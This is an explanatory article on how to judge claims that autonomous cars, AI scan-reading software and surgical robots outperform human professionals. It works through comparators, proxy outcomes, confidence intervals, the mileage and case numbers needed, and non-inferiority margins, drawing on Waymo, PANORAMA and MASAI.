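# Claims that autonomous and robotic systems outperform human professionals: how strong is the evidence?

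## What is being claimed when a machine is said to outperform a professional?

Companies, hospitals and newspapers regularly report that a machine drives, reads medical scans or performs surgery better than professionals do. Each report rests on a comparison in which a machine scored better than some group of people on a particular measure of the work. How much the comparison is worth depends on details that headlines omit, and these are quite different for driving, radiology and surgery.

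Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, than average human drivers would have had. A 2025 press release from Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, is titled *AI can detect pancreatic cancer better than radiologists*. In 2016 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published Eliza Strickland's report *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, about a robot that sews intestines back together.

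These claims are of different kinds. Waymo's compares rates of real events on public streets, with the human rate drawn from police records. The pancreatic claim concerns scans that hospitals already had on file, and no patient's treatment depended on the software's answer. The robot sewed pig intestine, and researchers stepped in to help it in about 40% of its trials. Even if all three claims are true, we still don't know whether the pancreatic software would save lives or whether the robot could safely operate on a person.

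### Seven parts of a claim

A claim that a machine outperforms a professional has seven parts: the system and its version, the task, the comparator (the human performance used for comparison), the cases, the outcome measured, the conditions, and the size and certainty of the difference. If any part is unspecified, the claim can mean several things.

The version matters because developers keep changing their software. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars 68% below that of human drivers, but ties the figure to the company's current technology and locations. The task is usually narrower than the job. For example, software that looks for pancreatic tumours does one of the many things a radiologist does with an abdominal scan.

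A claim that a machine outperforms professionals depends on which people it was compared with. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia that did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. That result fits "better than most radiologists" more closely than "better than radiologists", but four people are weak evidence for either claim. The claim also depends on the conditions, meaning the time, information, help and money that each side had. In another example from the essay, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles on which paid crowd workers averaged about 64%, but it spent roughly $3,000 per puzzle, and a person can solve one for about $5.

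A report of a difference needs absolute numbers as well as a percentage, because the percentage alone doesn't show how rare the event was. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death, for instance, is a fall from 0.21 to 0.01 per million miles.

### Who does the work

A result should be attributed to whoever did the work, which is not always obvious with these machines. An autonomous system does the task without a person controlling or continuously supervising it. A supervised system does the task while a person watches and must step in when needed, so its results should be attributed to both. A surgeon-controlled robot makes only the movements a surgeon directs.

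For cars, the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver remains fully responsible and has to watch the road. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, puts this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its operating domain, the set of roads and conditions in which it is allowed to work, and needs no human driver there. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 and Waymo's taxis are Level 4, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (At Level 3 the system drives but a person must take over on request. Level 5 would be a car that can drive itself anywhere, and none exists.)

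The level of driving automation depends on the role that the design gives the person, not on what the person actually does. SAE International's standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. This person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The level also depends on which feature is in use, so one car can change level during a trip, and one company's records can mix driverless and supervised operation. Of 89 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under human supervision, so only the 64 are relevant to a claim about an autonomous system.

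In surgery, a "robot" is usually a tool that the surgeon controls. With the da Vinci, the dominant model, a surgeon sits at a console and tiny instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's movements. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) covers the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 work under the surgeon's continuous control, four can carry out a preprogrammed action, and three can also plan the work for the individual patient. One of those three, the TSolution One, mills bone for a knee or hip implant while the surgeon watches and can intervene. All 49 need a surgeon. So if patients do better after da Vinci surgery, surgeons using a different tool achieved that result, and it doesn't support the claim that robots operate better than surgeons.

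Levels of autonomy are less settled for surgery than for driving. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at Level 3 of 5, whereas Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call robotic bone milling a level-4 action, along with laser eye surgery. They agree that the machine cuts in a programmed sequence after the surgeon has approved the plan. A level number in a report on surgery is close to useless unless the writer names the scale.

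The intestine-sewing robot counts as a supervised system here, and its inventors spoke of "supervised autonomy". The pancreatic study tested scan-reading software alone, but Dawid Rutkowski, one of the researchers, describes it in Karolinska Institutet's release as a support for radiologists. A radiologist using the software could perform better or worse than the software alone.

### The measures

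Scoring a person or program that reads scans requires a reference standard, which is the method used to decide the right answers. Suppose software flags a shadow that a panel of three radiologists considers harmless, and a biopsy later finds cancer in it. The software made a mistake if the panel's opinion is the reference standard, but if the biopsy is, the software was right and the panel missed a cancer. A study that uses the panel's opinion as the standard cannot show that a machine outperforms the panel, because it counts every disagreement as the machine's error.

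Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, a radiologist who flags 80 of the 100 has a sensitivity of 80%. If the radiologist also clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, the specificity is 90%, and the other 90 people get a false alarm. Anyone can raise sensitivity by flagging more scans, but this lowers specificity, so either number alone is weak evidence that a machine outperforms a radiologist.

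The AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC) measures performance without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a reader or model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Say software gives two cancer patients scores of 90 and 40, and two healthy people scores of 60 and 10. The cancer patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. A clinic, however, has to choose a score above which it calls people back. In this example, a cut-off of 50 misses one of the two cancers and a cut-off of 30 catches both, although the AUC is the same.

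For driving, the basic measure is incidents per million miles, where an incident is one vehicle's involvement in a crash of a given kind. Suppose 6 cars in a robotaxi fleet crash in 3 million miles, a rate of 2. Human drivers in the same town have 400 two-car collisions in 200 million miles, which involve 800 vehicles and give a rate of 4, so the fleet looks twice as safe. An analyst who counts the humans' collisions instead of their vehicles gets a rate of 2, the same as the fleet's.

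Six crashes is also a small number, and luck could easily have made it three or ten. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 6 crashes in 3 million miles, the interval is about 0.7 to 4.4 crashes per million miles, which includes the human rate of 4. For 60 crashes in 30 million miles, the rate is still 2 per million, but the interval narrows to 1.5 to 2.6.

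Finally, a study may aim to show that the new method is better (superiority) or only that it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance (non-inferiority). Suppose researchers will accept a loss of 5 percentage points in sensitivity. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points below the radiologists to 2 points above, the software is non-inferior but not superior. If it runs from 1 to 5 points above, the software is also superior. If it runs from 4 to 2 points below, the software is non-inferior even though it is clearly worse. The margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, here up to five more missed cancers in every hundred, and a press office that changes "non-inferior" to "as good as" omits that judgement.

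### The pancreatic claim, filled in

The Karolinska press release is based on the PANORAMA study. The abstract of *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans, Rutkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the seven parts. Karolinska Institutet's release describes what the system consists of, and OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* describes what material the radiologists had.

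| Part | PANORAMA |
|---|---|
| System and version | The three best algorithms from an international benchmark, combined into one system |
| Task | Scoring how likely a contrast-enhanced CT scan is to show pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer |
| Comparator | The average of 68 radiologists from 40 centres in 12 countries, with a median of 9 years' experience |
| Cases | 391 patients, of whom 144 (37%) had the cancer |
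| Outcome | AUC, with tissue examination and at least three years of follow-up as the reference standard |
| Conditions | Stored scans; readers had no clinical history and no earlier scans |
| Size and certainty | AUC 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89–0.94) against 0.88 (0.85–0.91); non-inferior with a margin of 0.05, then superior |

The study is careful for a test on stored scans. The researchers fixed their statistical plan in advance and kept the test patients separate from those used to train the software. Given one random patient with the cancer and one without, the software ranks the pair correctly about 92 times in 100 and the radiologists about 88 times. The difference between the two scores is more certain than their overlapping confidence intervals suggest, because the software and the radiologists judged the same patients, and a hard case tends to lower both scores together.

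Even so, the title of the press release is broader than the results in the table justify. The software beat the radiologists' average, so some individual radiologists may have done better. The test set was enriched, meaning that disease was much more common in it than in practice, and the radiologists lacked information they would often have at work.

### Proxies and the outcomes people care about

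AUC is a proxy outcome. Researchers can measure it quickly and expect it to correlate with the outcomes people care about, such as deaths, injuries, missed cancers and complications. Proxies are popular because deaths are rare and a missed cancer may take years to surface.

Some proxies are closer to the final outcome than others. The comparison in Strickland's report measured how evenly the surgeons and the robot placed their stitches and how well the join resisted leaks. Leak resistance is the more telling measure, because a leaking bowel is a serious complication. Smoothness of movement is a more distant proxy. Axel Krieger, who works on a robot for gallbladder surgery, told the radio programme Science Friday that it was slower than the one surgeon in a small comparison but moved more smoothly. Smoother movement may well spare patients some injuries, but researchers would have to show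 that it does.

In driving, the number of minor contacts is a weak proxy for safety. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 22% of 736 such incidents to the police. By Waymo's own estimate, 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A fleet could halve its minor contacts without preventing any injuries. Waymo's main figures are for injuries and airbag deployments, which makes them much more informative than a count of contacts.

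No study seems to have shown yet that software for reading pancreatic scans improves patients' outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of the field, covers PANORAMA and PANDA, the latter a study of software that reads CT scans made without contrast dye. According to the review, neither shows that using the software leads to diagnosis at an earlier stage, more operable tumours or longer survival.

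### From the bench to everyday use

Evidence about a new machine tends to start with bench tests on simulators, plastic models or laboratory tissue. These tests can show that the machine can do the task under conditions that others can repeat, but they cannot show how patients fare. Many surgical robots reach hospitals with little more evidence than this on the public record. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 robots they examined.

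The next type of test uses stored cases, often in a reader study such as PANORAMA, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of old scans outside their normal work. Researchers can test dozens of people and a machine on identical cases without risk to anyone, and they already know how each case turned out. But they cannot learn how a doctor would act on the software's answer or whether the patient would benefit. Adding more cases does not remove these limits. PANDA tested its software on the records of 20,530 consecutive patients without affecting anyone's care.

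In a prospective study, the machine works on patients as they arrive, including those with blurred scans or unusual anatomy, and staff may or may not act on its output. Rutkowski names such studies as the next aim for the pancreatic software. They can expose failures that tests on a tidy archive would miss. Unless they include a comparison group, however, they can't show what would have happened without the machine.

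A randomised trial creates a comparison group by letting chance decide who gets the machine. Any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance can be attributed to the machine. This is the best available way to link a machine to outcomes such as cancers found in time or complications avoided. However, trials are slow, and their results apply to the version tested, which the developer may have replaced by the time they appear. Few trials are large enough to detect a rare harm.

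Monitoring after release can catch rare harms because it covers everyday use on a scale that no trial matches. Waymo's claim relies on this kind of evidence. But the cases are not randomly assigned, so the analyst has to adjust for differences in streets, traffic and reporting, and may miss important ones. The necessary data may also be unavailable, because US rules require robotaxi companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

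## How many miles, scans or operations does such a claim need?

The percentage uncertainty in a crash rate depends almost entirely on the number of crashes counted, however many miles the fleet drove. If one fleet has 16 crashes in 1 million miles and another has 16 in 100 million, the second rate is a hundred times lower. Both rates are uncertain by the same percentage, though, because luck could have moved either count by the same amount.

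Analysts usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have λ crashes on average over some distance, the probability of k crashes is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. The count typically differs from λ by about √λ, its standard deviation. After x crashes, an analyst can estimate the rate with a 95% margin of error of roughly ±1.96/√x, as a fraction of the estimate. The margin is ±49% for 16 crashes, ±20% for 100 and ±5% for 1,600. Halving it requires four times as many crashes.

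The model rests on assumptions that *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out for road testing. Events must occur one at a time, one event must not make another more likely, and the expected number of events must grow in proportion to distance. The driving must also be representative of the conditions the car will meet in use. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a constant rate suits a finished car in unchanging surroundings, but developers update their cars during testing and send them to new places. If a company pools miles from five software versions, the average rate may not match the rate of any one version.

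The binomial distribution is the natural model for operations and scans. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes is n!/(k!(n−k)!) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). When failures are rare, the two models give nearly the same answers.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Suppose a surgeon has done n operations without a death, and each carries the same risk of death, p. The probability of this record is (1−p)^n. We can find the highest plausible risk by setting this probability to 5% and solving for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

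The rule of three says that if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its risk is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, for n above 30, as a check on reports of zero complications. After 50 operations without a death, the true risk of death could still be 6%.

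The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the rule, warns that combining several bounds adds to the pessimism. If a surgeon has had no deaths and no major bleeds in 100 operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 3% for each risk, and adding the two gives 6% for the risk of either. Applying the rule directly to the combined outcome, which also has not occurred in 100 operations, gives 3%.

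With fewer than about 30 attempts, solving the equation exactly is better. The gallbladder robot that Axel Krieger works on succeeded in all eight of its trials. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower end is the success rate p for which p^8 = 0.025, which is 63%. (Putting the whole 5% at the lower end gives 69%.) A robot that failed one operation in five would still have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Showing a success rate of at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row, and showing at least 99% would take about 300.

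### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. When the report was published, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since passed 271 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance in the RAND calculation.

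The required distance rises with the confidence level, from 64 million miles at 50% to 422 million at 99%. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components.

The required mileage also depends on how safe human drivers are, since a lower death rate takes more miles to match. The US rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles. In 2025, however, the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The full-year rate is probably the fairer benchmark, and it gives 272 million miles, almost the same as in 2016.

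A driverless fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20%, and how far to show that the rate was 20% lower than human drivers' rate. The second calculation uses 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rate really is 20% lower.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
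|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row follows from the precision formula above. For ±20%, 1.96/√x must equal 0.2, so x is 96 deaths, which take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement, but a fleet that really was 20% better would have only an even chance of passing that test. At the death rate for the first half of 2026, the 8.8 and 11 billion miles rise to 9.4 and 12.1 billion.

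The first row is a pass-or-fail test, and the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 contains the same formula. Betschinske and colleagues explain it with automatic emergency braking, where the event to avoid is braking for no reason. The system fails if the event happens before the end of the set distance, and the testers may not extend the distance to get a pass. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A test planned from the start to allow one death needs 435 million miles to keep the chance of a false pass at 5%. But if the company begins with the first test and moves to the second after a death, that chance rises to 7.6%, and further extensions raise it again.

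Zhao and colleagues object that road miles are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may already have grounds for confidence, such as a separately verified system that brings the car to a safe stop. The paper's method combines this prior confidence with the test results and assumes as little else as possible. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles instead of the 275 million. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. The reduction therefore depends on the earlier evidence, and a company that wants to claim it has to justify the 90% confidence.

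### Large differences need little data

Showing a modest improvement in a very rare outcome takes billions of miles, but that figure is often quoted as though it applied to every safety claim about driverless cars. A large improvement in a more common outcome takes far fewer miles to show, and a short calculation gives the number.

We treat the human crash rate as known. If human drivers would average N crashes over the test distance, and the machine's crash rate is r times theirs, the machine would average rN crashes.

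1. The analyst calls the machine safer if its count is below N − 1.96√N. A machine no better than people would pass about 2.5% of the time.
2. The machine's own count varies too. In 80% of tests it stays below rN + 0.84√(rN).
3. The test has 80% power when these two numbers are equal. Solving for N gives N = (1.96 + 0.84√r)² / (1 − r)².

For an 80% reduction, r is 0.2 and N is 8.5, or about 9 crashes. For a 20% reduction, r is 0.8 and N is about 184. These are the crashes expected of human drivers, and the machine should have fewer. The table converts these counts to miles, first for crashes with serious injury or death, using Waymo's figure of 0.21 per million miles for human drivers in its cities, and then for deaths, using the 2025 national rate.

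| True reduction | Crashes or deaths expected of human drivers | Miles, serious-injury crashes | Miles, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.5 | 41 million | 775 million |
| 50% | 26 | 124 million | 2.4 billion |
| 20% | 184 | 875 million | 17 billion |
| 10% | 760 | 3.6 billion | 69 billion |

Waymo's fleet has driven more than six times the 41 million miles in the first row, but less than a third of the 875 million in the third row. That is enough data to show a very large reduction in serious-injury crashes, but not to detect a small one reliably.

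The formula assumes that counts follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide when they are small. If human drivers would be expected to have 8.5 crashes, the machine passes an exact Poisson test only if it has two or fewer, and a machine that is 80% safer has a 76% chance of passing. If 9 are expected, it can have three crashes and still pass, which raises the chance to 89%. Planners working with numbers this low should do the exact calculation.

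Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles for a 20% reduction in deaths is lower than the 17 billion here, mainly because their test is more lenient, with a 5% chance of a false pass instead of 2.5%. Their formula also uses the machine's smaller variation in both steps, which makes the result far too low for large improvements. For an 80% reduction, it gives about 177 million miles, but by their own first calculation even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact version of their test needs about 580 million miles for an 80% reduction. They say their approximation is meant for more than 30 events, and their headline figures are well inside that range.

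All these distances are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock stress that it isn't, partly because people fail to report many crashes and partly because the rate keeps changing (in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles). If the human rate is also an estimate, the comparison needs more miles than the table shows.

### Cancers and the people who look for them

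In screening, the scarce events are cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. At six per 1,000, a study would have to screen 100,000 women to find 600 cancers.

A study's estimate of sensitivity depends only on the women in it who have cancer. If software catches 80% of 600 cancers, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points. A study of 1,000 women would include only about six cancers, too few to measure sensitivity well. If the software caught five of them, the interval would run from 36% to nearly 100%. The same study would measure a specificity of 90% to within about 2 points, because nearly all the women in it don't have cancer.

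Comparisons need even more data. Suppose a trial randomly assigns women to screening with or without AI, and the AI raises sensitivity from 80% to 85%. The trial would need about 900 cancers in each group, or roughly 300,000 women in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

Most researchers avoid needing such numbers by using enriched test sets, in which disease is more common than in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 reader studies in which radiologists looked for cancer with and without AI. The median study had about 160 cases, and on average around half were cancers. A study with 80 cancers can estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 9 percentage points, though a comparison on the same scans can be more precise.

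The number of radiologists also matters. The studies in the review had between 2 and 18 readers, with a median of 5.5. Radiologists differ in skill and in how readily they call a shadow suspicious, so a small group may be better or worse than the average for the profession. If individual sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average of five readers has a standard error of 8/√5, or 3.6 points, even if each reads a million scans. With 68 readers, as in the PANORAMA study of pancreatic cancer, the standard error is about 1 point.

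Statisticians treat both the radiologists and the cases as samples, so that the confidence interval accounts for variation among radiologists as well as among patients. A study that treats only the cases as a sample can support a claim only about the radiologists who took part.

### Choosing how much worse is acceptable

Many studies of medical AI aim to show non-inferiority, partly because superiority may be impossible to show. *Determining the sample size required*, a paper on comparing medical devices with an external benchmark, explains that if a device is exactly as good as its benchmark, no number of patients can show that it is better. Kalra and Paddock suggest a non-inferiority test for autonomous cars too, if the public would accept one that might be very slightly worse than a human driver.

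The non-inferiority margin largely determines the size of the study, because the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap to be ruled out. *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence*, which compared software with endoscopists in diagnosing oesophageal cancer, used a margin of 10 percentage points and calculated a sample size of 238 biopsies for 90% power. The standard formula gives 238 if the software is assumed to be 5 points more accurate, as in an earlier study that found 83% accuracy for the software and 78% for the endoscopists. If both were 80% accurate, the same margin would require about 550 biopsies, and a 5-point margin would require about 2,200.

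A wider margin therefore requires a smaller sample, which makes it tempting to choose one. The British paper *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* uses a margin of 5 percentage points for breast screening instead of the traditional 10, and concedes that 5 might still be too large. If 100,000 women have 600 cancers among them, a 10-point loss of sensitivity means 60 more missed cancers, and a 5-point loss means 30.

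The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires drug companies to justify the non-inferiority margin on both clinical and statistical grounds. Its *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* adds that no single rule can cover every situation. The agency has since drafted a replacement, the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% stated a margin but only 45% justified it.

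The MASAI trial's success depended on the margin its researchers had chosen. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds after a clear screen, and had set a margin of 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times that of ordinary screening, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper end is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. Among almost 106,000 women, there were only about 175 interval cancers. If these had been evenly split between the groups, the interval would have reached about 1.35 and the trial would have failed even with the 20% margin.

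### Errors that more data cannot remove

Confidence intervals cover luck and nothing else. If a comparison is biased, more data narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate in police records to account for them. Waymo acknowledges that this correction has no straightforward confidence interval and that the national figure may not apply to the cities where it operates. If the true share in those cities were 20%, the corrected human rate would be too high, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to have 15% fewer injury crashes.

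In a test of a million miles, chance variation would usually mask the error, because at the human rate Waymo uses, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that distance is far too short to detect a 15% difference. By the formula above, though, 88 million miles would give this fleet an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and the company could announce in good faith that its cars were safer than people. An error of this size could not explain the 82% reduction that Waymo reports, but it could easily account for a reduction of 10 or 15%. Finding out would require better records of human crashes in those cities, since more driving would only make the false result look more certain.

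## Which humans should the machine be compared with, and on which cases?

Even an accurate human crash rate describes only a particular group of people. "Human drivers" includes drunk teenagers and sober bus drivers, and "radiologists" includes trainees and specialists who read only mammograms. A machine can outperform one group but not another, so the right comparison group depends on the decision at hand.

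| Comparator | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| The average practitioner, including the drunk and the tired | Whether a country would have less harm if machines took over a typical share of the work |
| An attentive, competent practitioner | Whether to license the machine, and whether it should have avoided a particular accident |
| A specialist | Whether a patient who has access to a specialist should accept the machine instead |
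| A professional in the same job | Whether a taxi firm or hospital should replace the people it employs |
| A person with the best current tools | Whether to buy the machine or better tools for people |
| The existing team | Whether to change how a whole service works |

The average driver is a fair comparison for national policy, because some of the people on the road are drunk or tired. It is a weaker comparison for a robotaxi passenger who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, probably with a sober driver.

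When choosing which humans to compare a machine with, researchers most easily overlook the existing team. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Suppose each catches 80% of cancers and the second catches half of those the first misses, so that the pair catches 90%. Software that catches 85% would outperform either radiologist alone, but the service would catch fewer cancers if the software replaced both.

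### Sober drivers and taxi drivers

A crash rate requires a count of crashes and a count of miles for the same drivers. Police often record whether a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

An analyst can remove drunk drivers from the human average with only a rough guess at how many miles they drive. Suppose they are 30% of the drivers in fatal crashes. If they drive 2% of all miles, everyone else's fatal-crash rate per mile is 0.70/0.98, or 71% of the average. If they drive 5%, it is 74%. Tiredness and phone use are much harder to remove because no blood test reveals them afterwards, so we don't know their share of crashes either.

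Analysts also can't use US national data to calculate a crash rate for ridehail drivers (those who work for services such as Uber) in a dense city. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI), explains that the data show what kinds of places crashes happen in but not how many miles people drive in those places. The data also leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police.

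To get one, the institute worked with Virginia Tech, General Motors and Cruise, GM's former robotaxi company. They recorded 5.6 million miles of ridehail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, leaving out the faster roads. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports 64.9 crashes per million miles.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives a far lower rate for Uber drivers in the same city, 15.5 crashes per million miles, based on data from California's regulator. The two groups of cars in the recorded study had rates of 36.2 and 50.5, before a statistical correction for missed crashes raised the estimate to 64.9. Cruise's driverless cars had rates of 58.6 in their pilot phase and 63.9 after full deployment, so they crashed either slightly less often than human ridehail drivers or about four times as often, depending on which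 human rate the analyst picks.

Most of the gap probably comes from what counts as a crash. Sensors in a car pick up light contacts that a driver would never report. Companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, so the higher human rate is the closer match, although Cruise had an obvious interest in using it. More serious crashes are easier to compare. The recorded drivers had 66 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, or 11.8 per million miles. Cruise found no sign that either group's equipment had missed any.

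### Newer cars

The human crash rate also depends on the car. Robotaxis are new cars, and new cars driven by people often have automatic emergency braking and other aids. If robotaxis crash less often than the average car, part of the difference might disappear in a comparison with other new cars.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compares insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims from human driving. It counts third-party liability claims, in which somebody else seeks compensation for injury or damage. The human baseline came from the reinsurer Swiss Re and covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Waymo (2024). Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance, according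 to Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*, so the reductions were 88% and 92%.

The second baseline included only newer cars, from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Against these the reductions were 86% and 90%, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. Working backwards, people in newer cars would have had about 64 property claims and 20 injury claims. So newer cars do better than the average car, but they account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage. (People who buy new cars may also drive differently from other people, and this baseline can't separate the driver from the car.)

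With only two injury claims against an expected 26, the 95% confidence interval for the count runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which means a reduction of between 72% and 99%. Even the low end is a large improvement, but both claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. A more basic limitation is that liability claims mainly cover crashes for which the insured driver is at least partly to blame. If a robotaxi braked abruptly and the car behind ran into it, the claim would usually go to the other driver's insurer.

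An earlier round of this insurance research also includes a rare figure for professional drivers. Trained drivers who manually drove Waymo's cars for 14.4 million miles to collect data had 0.55 injury claims per million miles, against 1.01 for the human baseline. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, trained drivers and well-kept cars alone would remove nearly half of the injury claims.

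### A driver who is always paying attention

Nobody can measure the crash rate of perfectly attentive drivers, so Waymo simulates such a driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger as it develops.

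1. Engineers construct a scenario in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. They draw on crash records, test-track recordings and Waymo's own driving.
2. The simulated driver reacts after a delay. The delay comes from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and it is shorter when the surprising event unfolds quickly.
3. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome.
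4. Waymo's software faces the same scenario. To pass, it must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious-injury events, within every group of similar scenarios.

The model is a demanding benchmark because every real driver sometimes looks away from the road and can swerve the wrong way. When the researchers reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced the driver who had to respond with the model, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%.

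The test also covers only conflicts that someone else starts, so a car could pass and still cause crashes. It excludes sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so nobody can convert the result into a crash rate. Waymo also chooses how fast the simulated driver reacts, and sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Passing means that the software responds to other people's mistakes at least as well as this simulated driver, which is a much weaker claim than that it drives more safely overall.

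### The driver in the law

British law compares automated vehicles with attentive drivers. Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains draft principles that require vehicles only to match careful and competent drivers. The principles describe this as a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Any comparison with human drivers should use data that sufficiently represents unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places and circumstances. The previous sections suggest that very little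 data of that kind exists.

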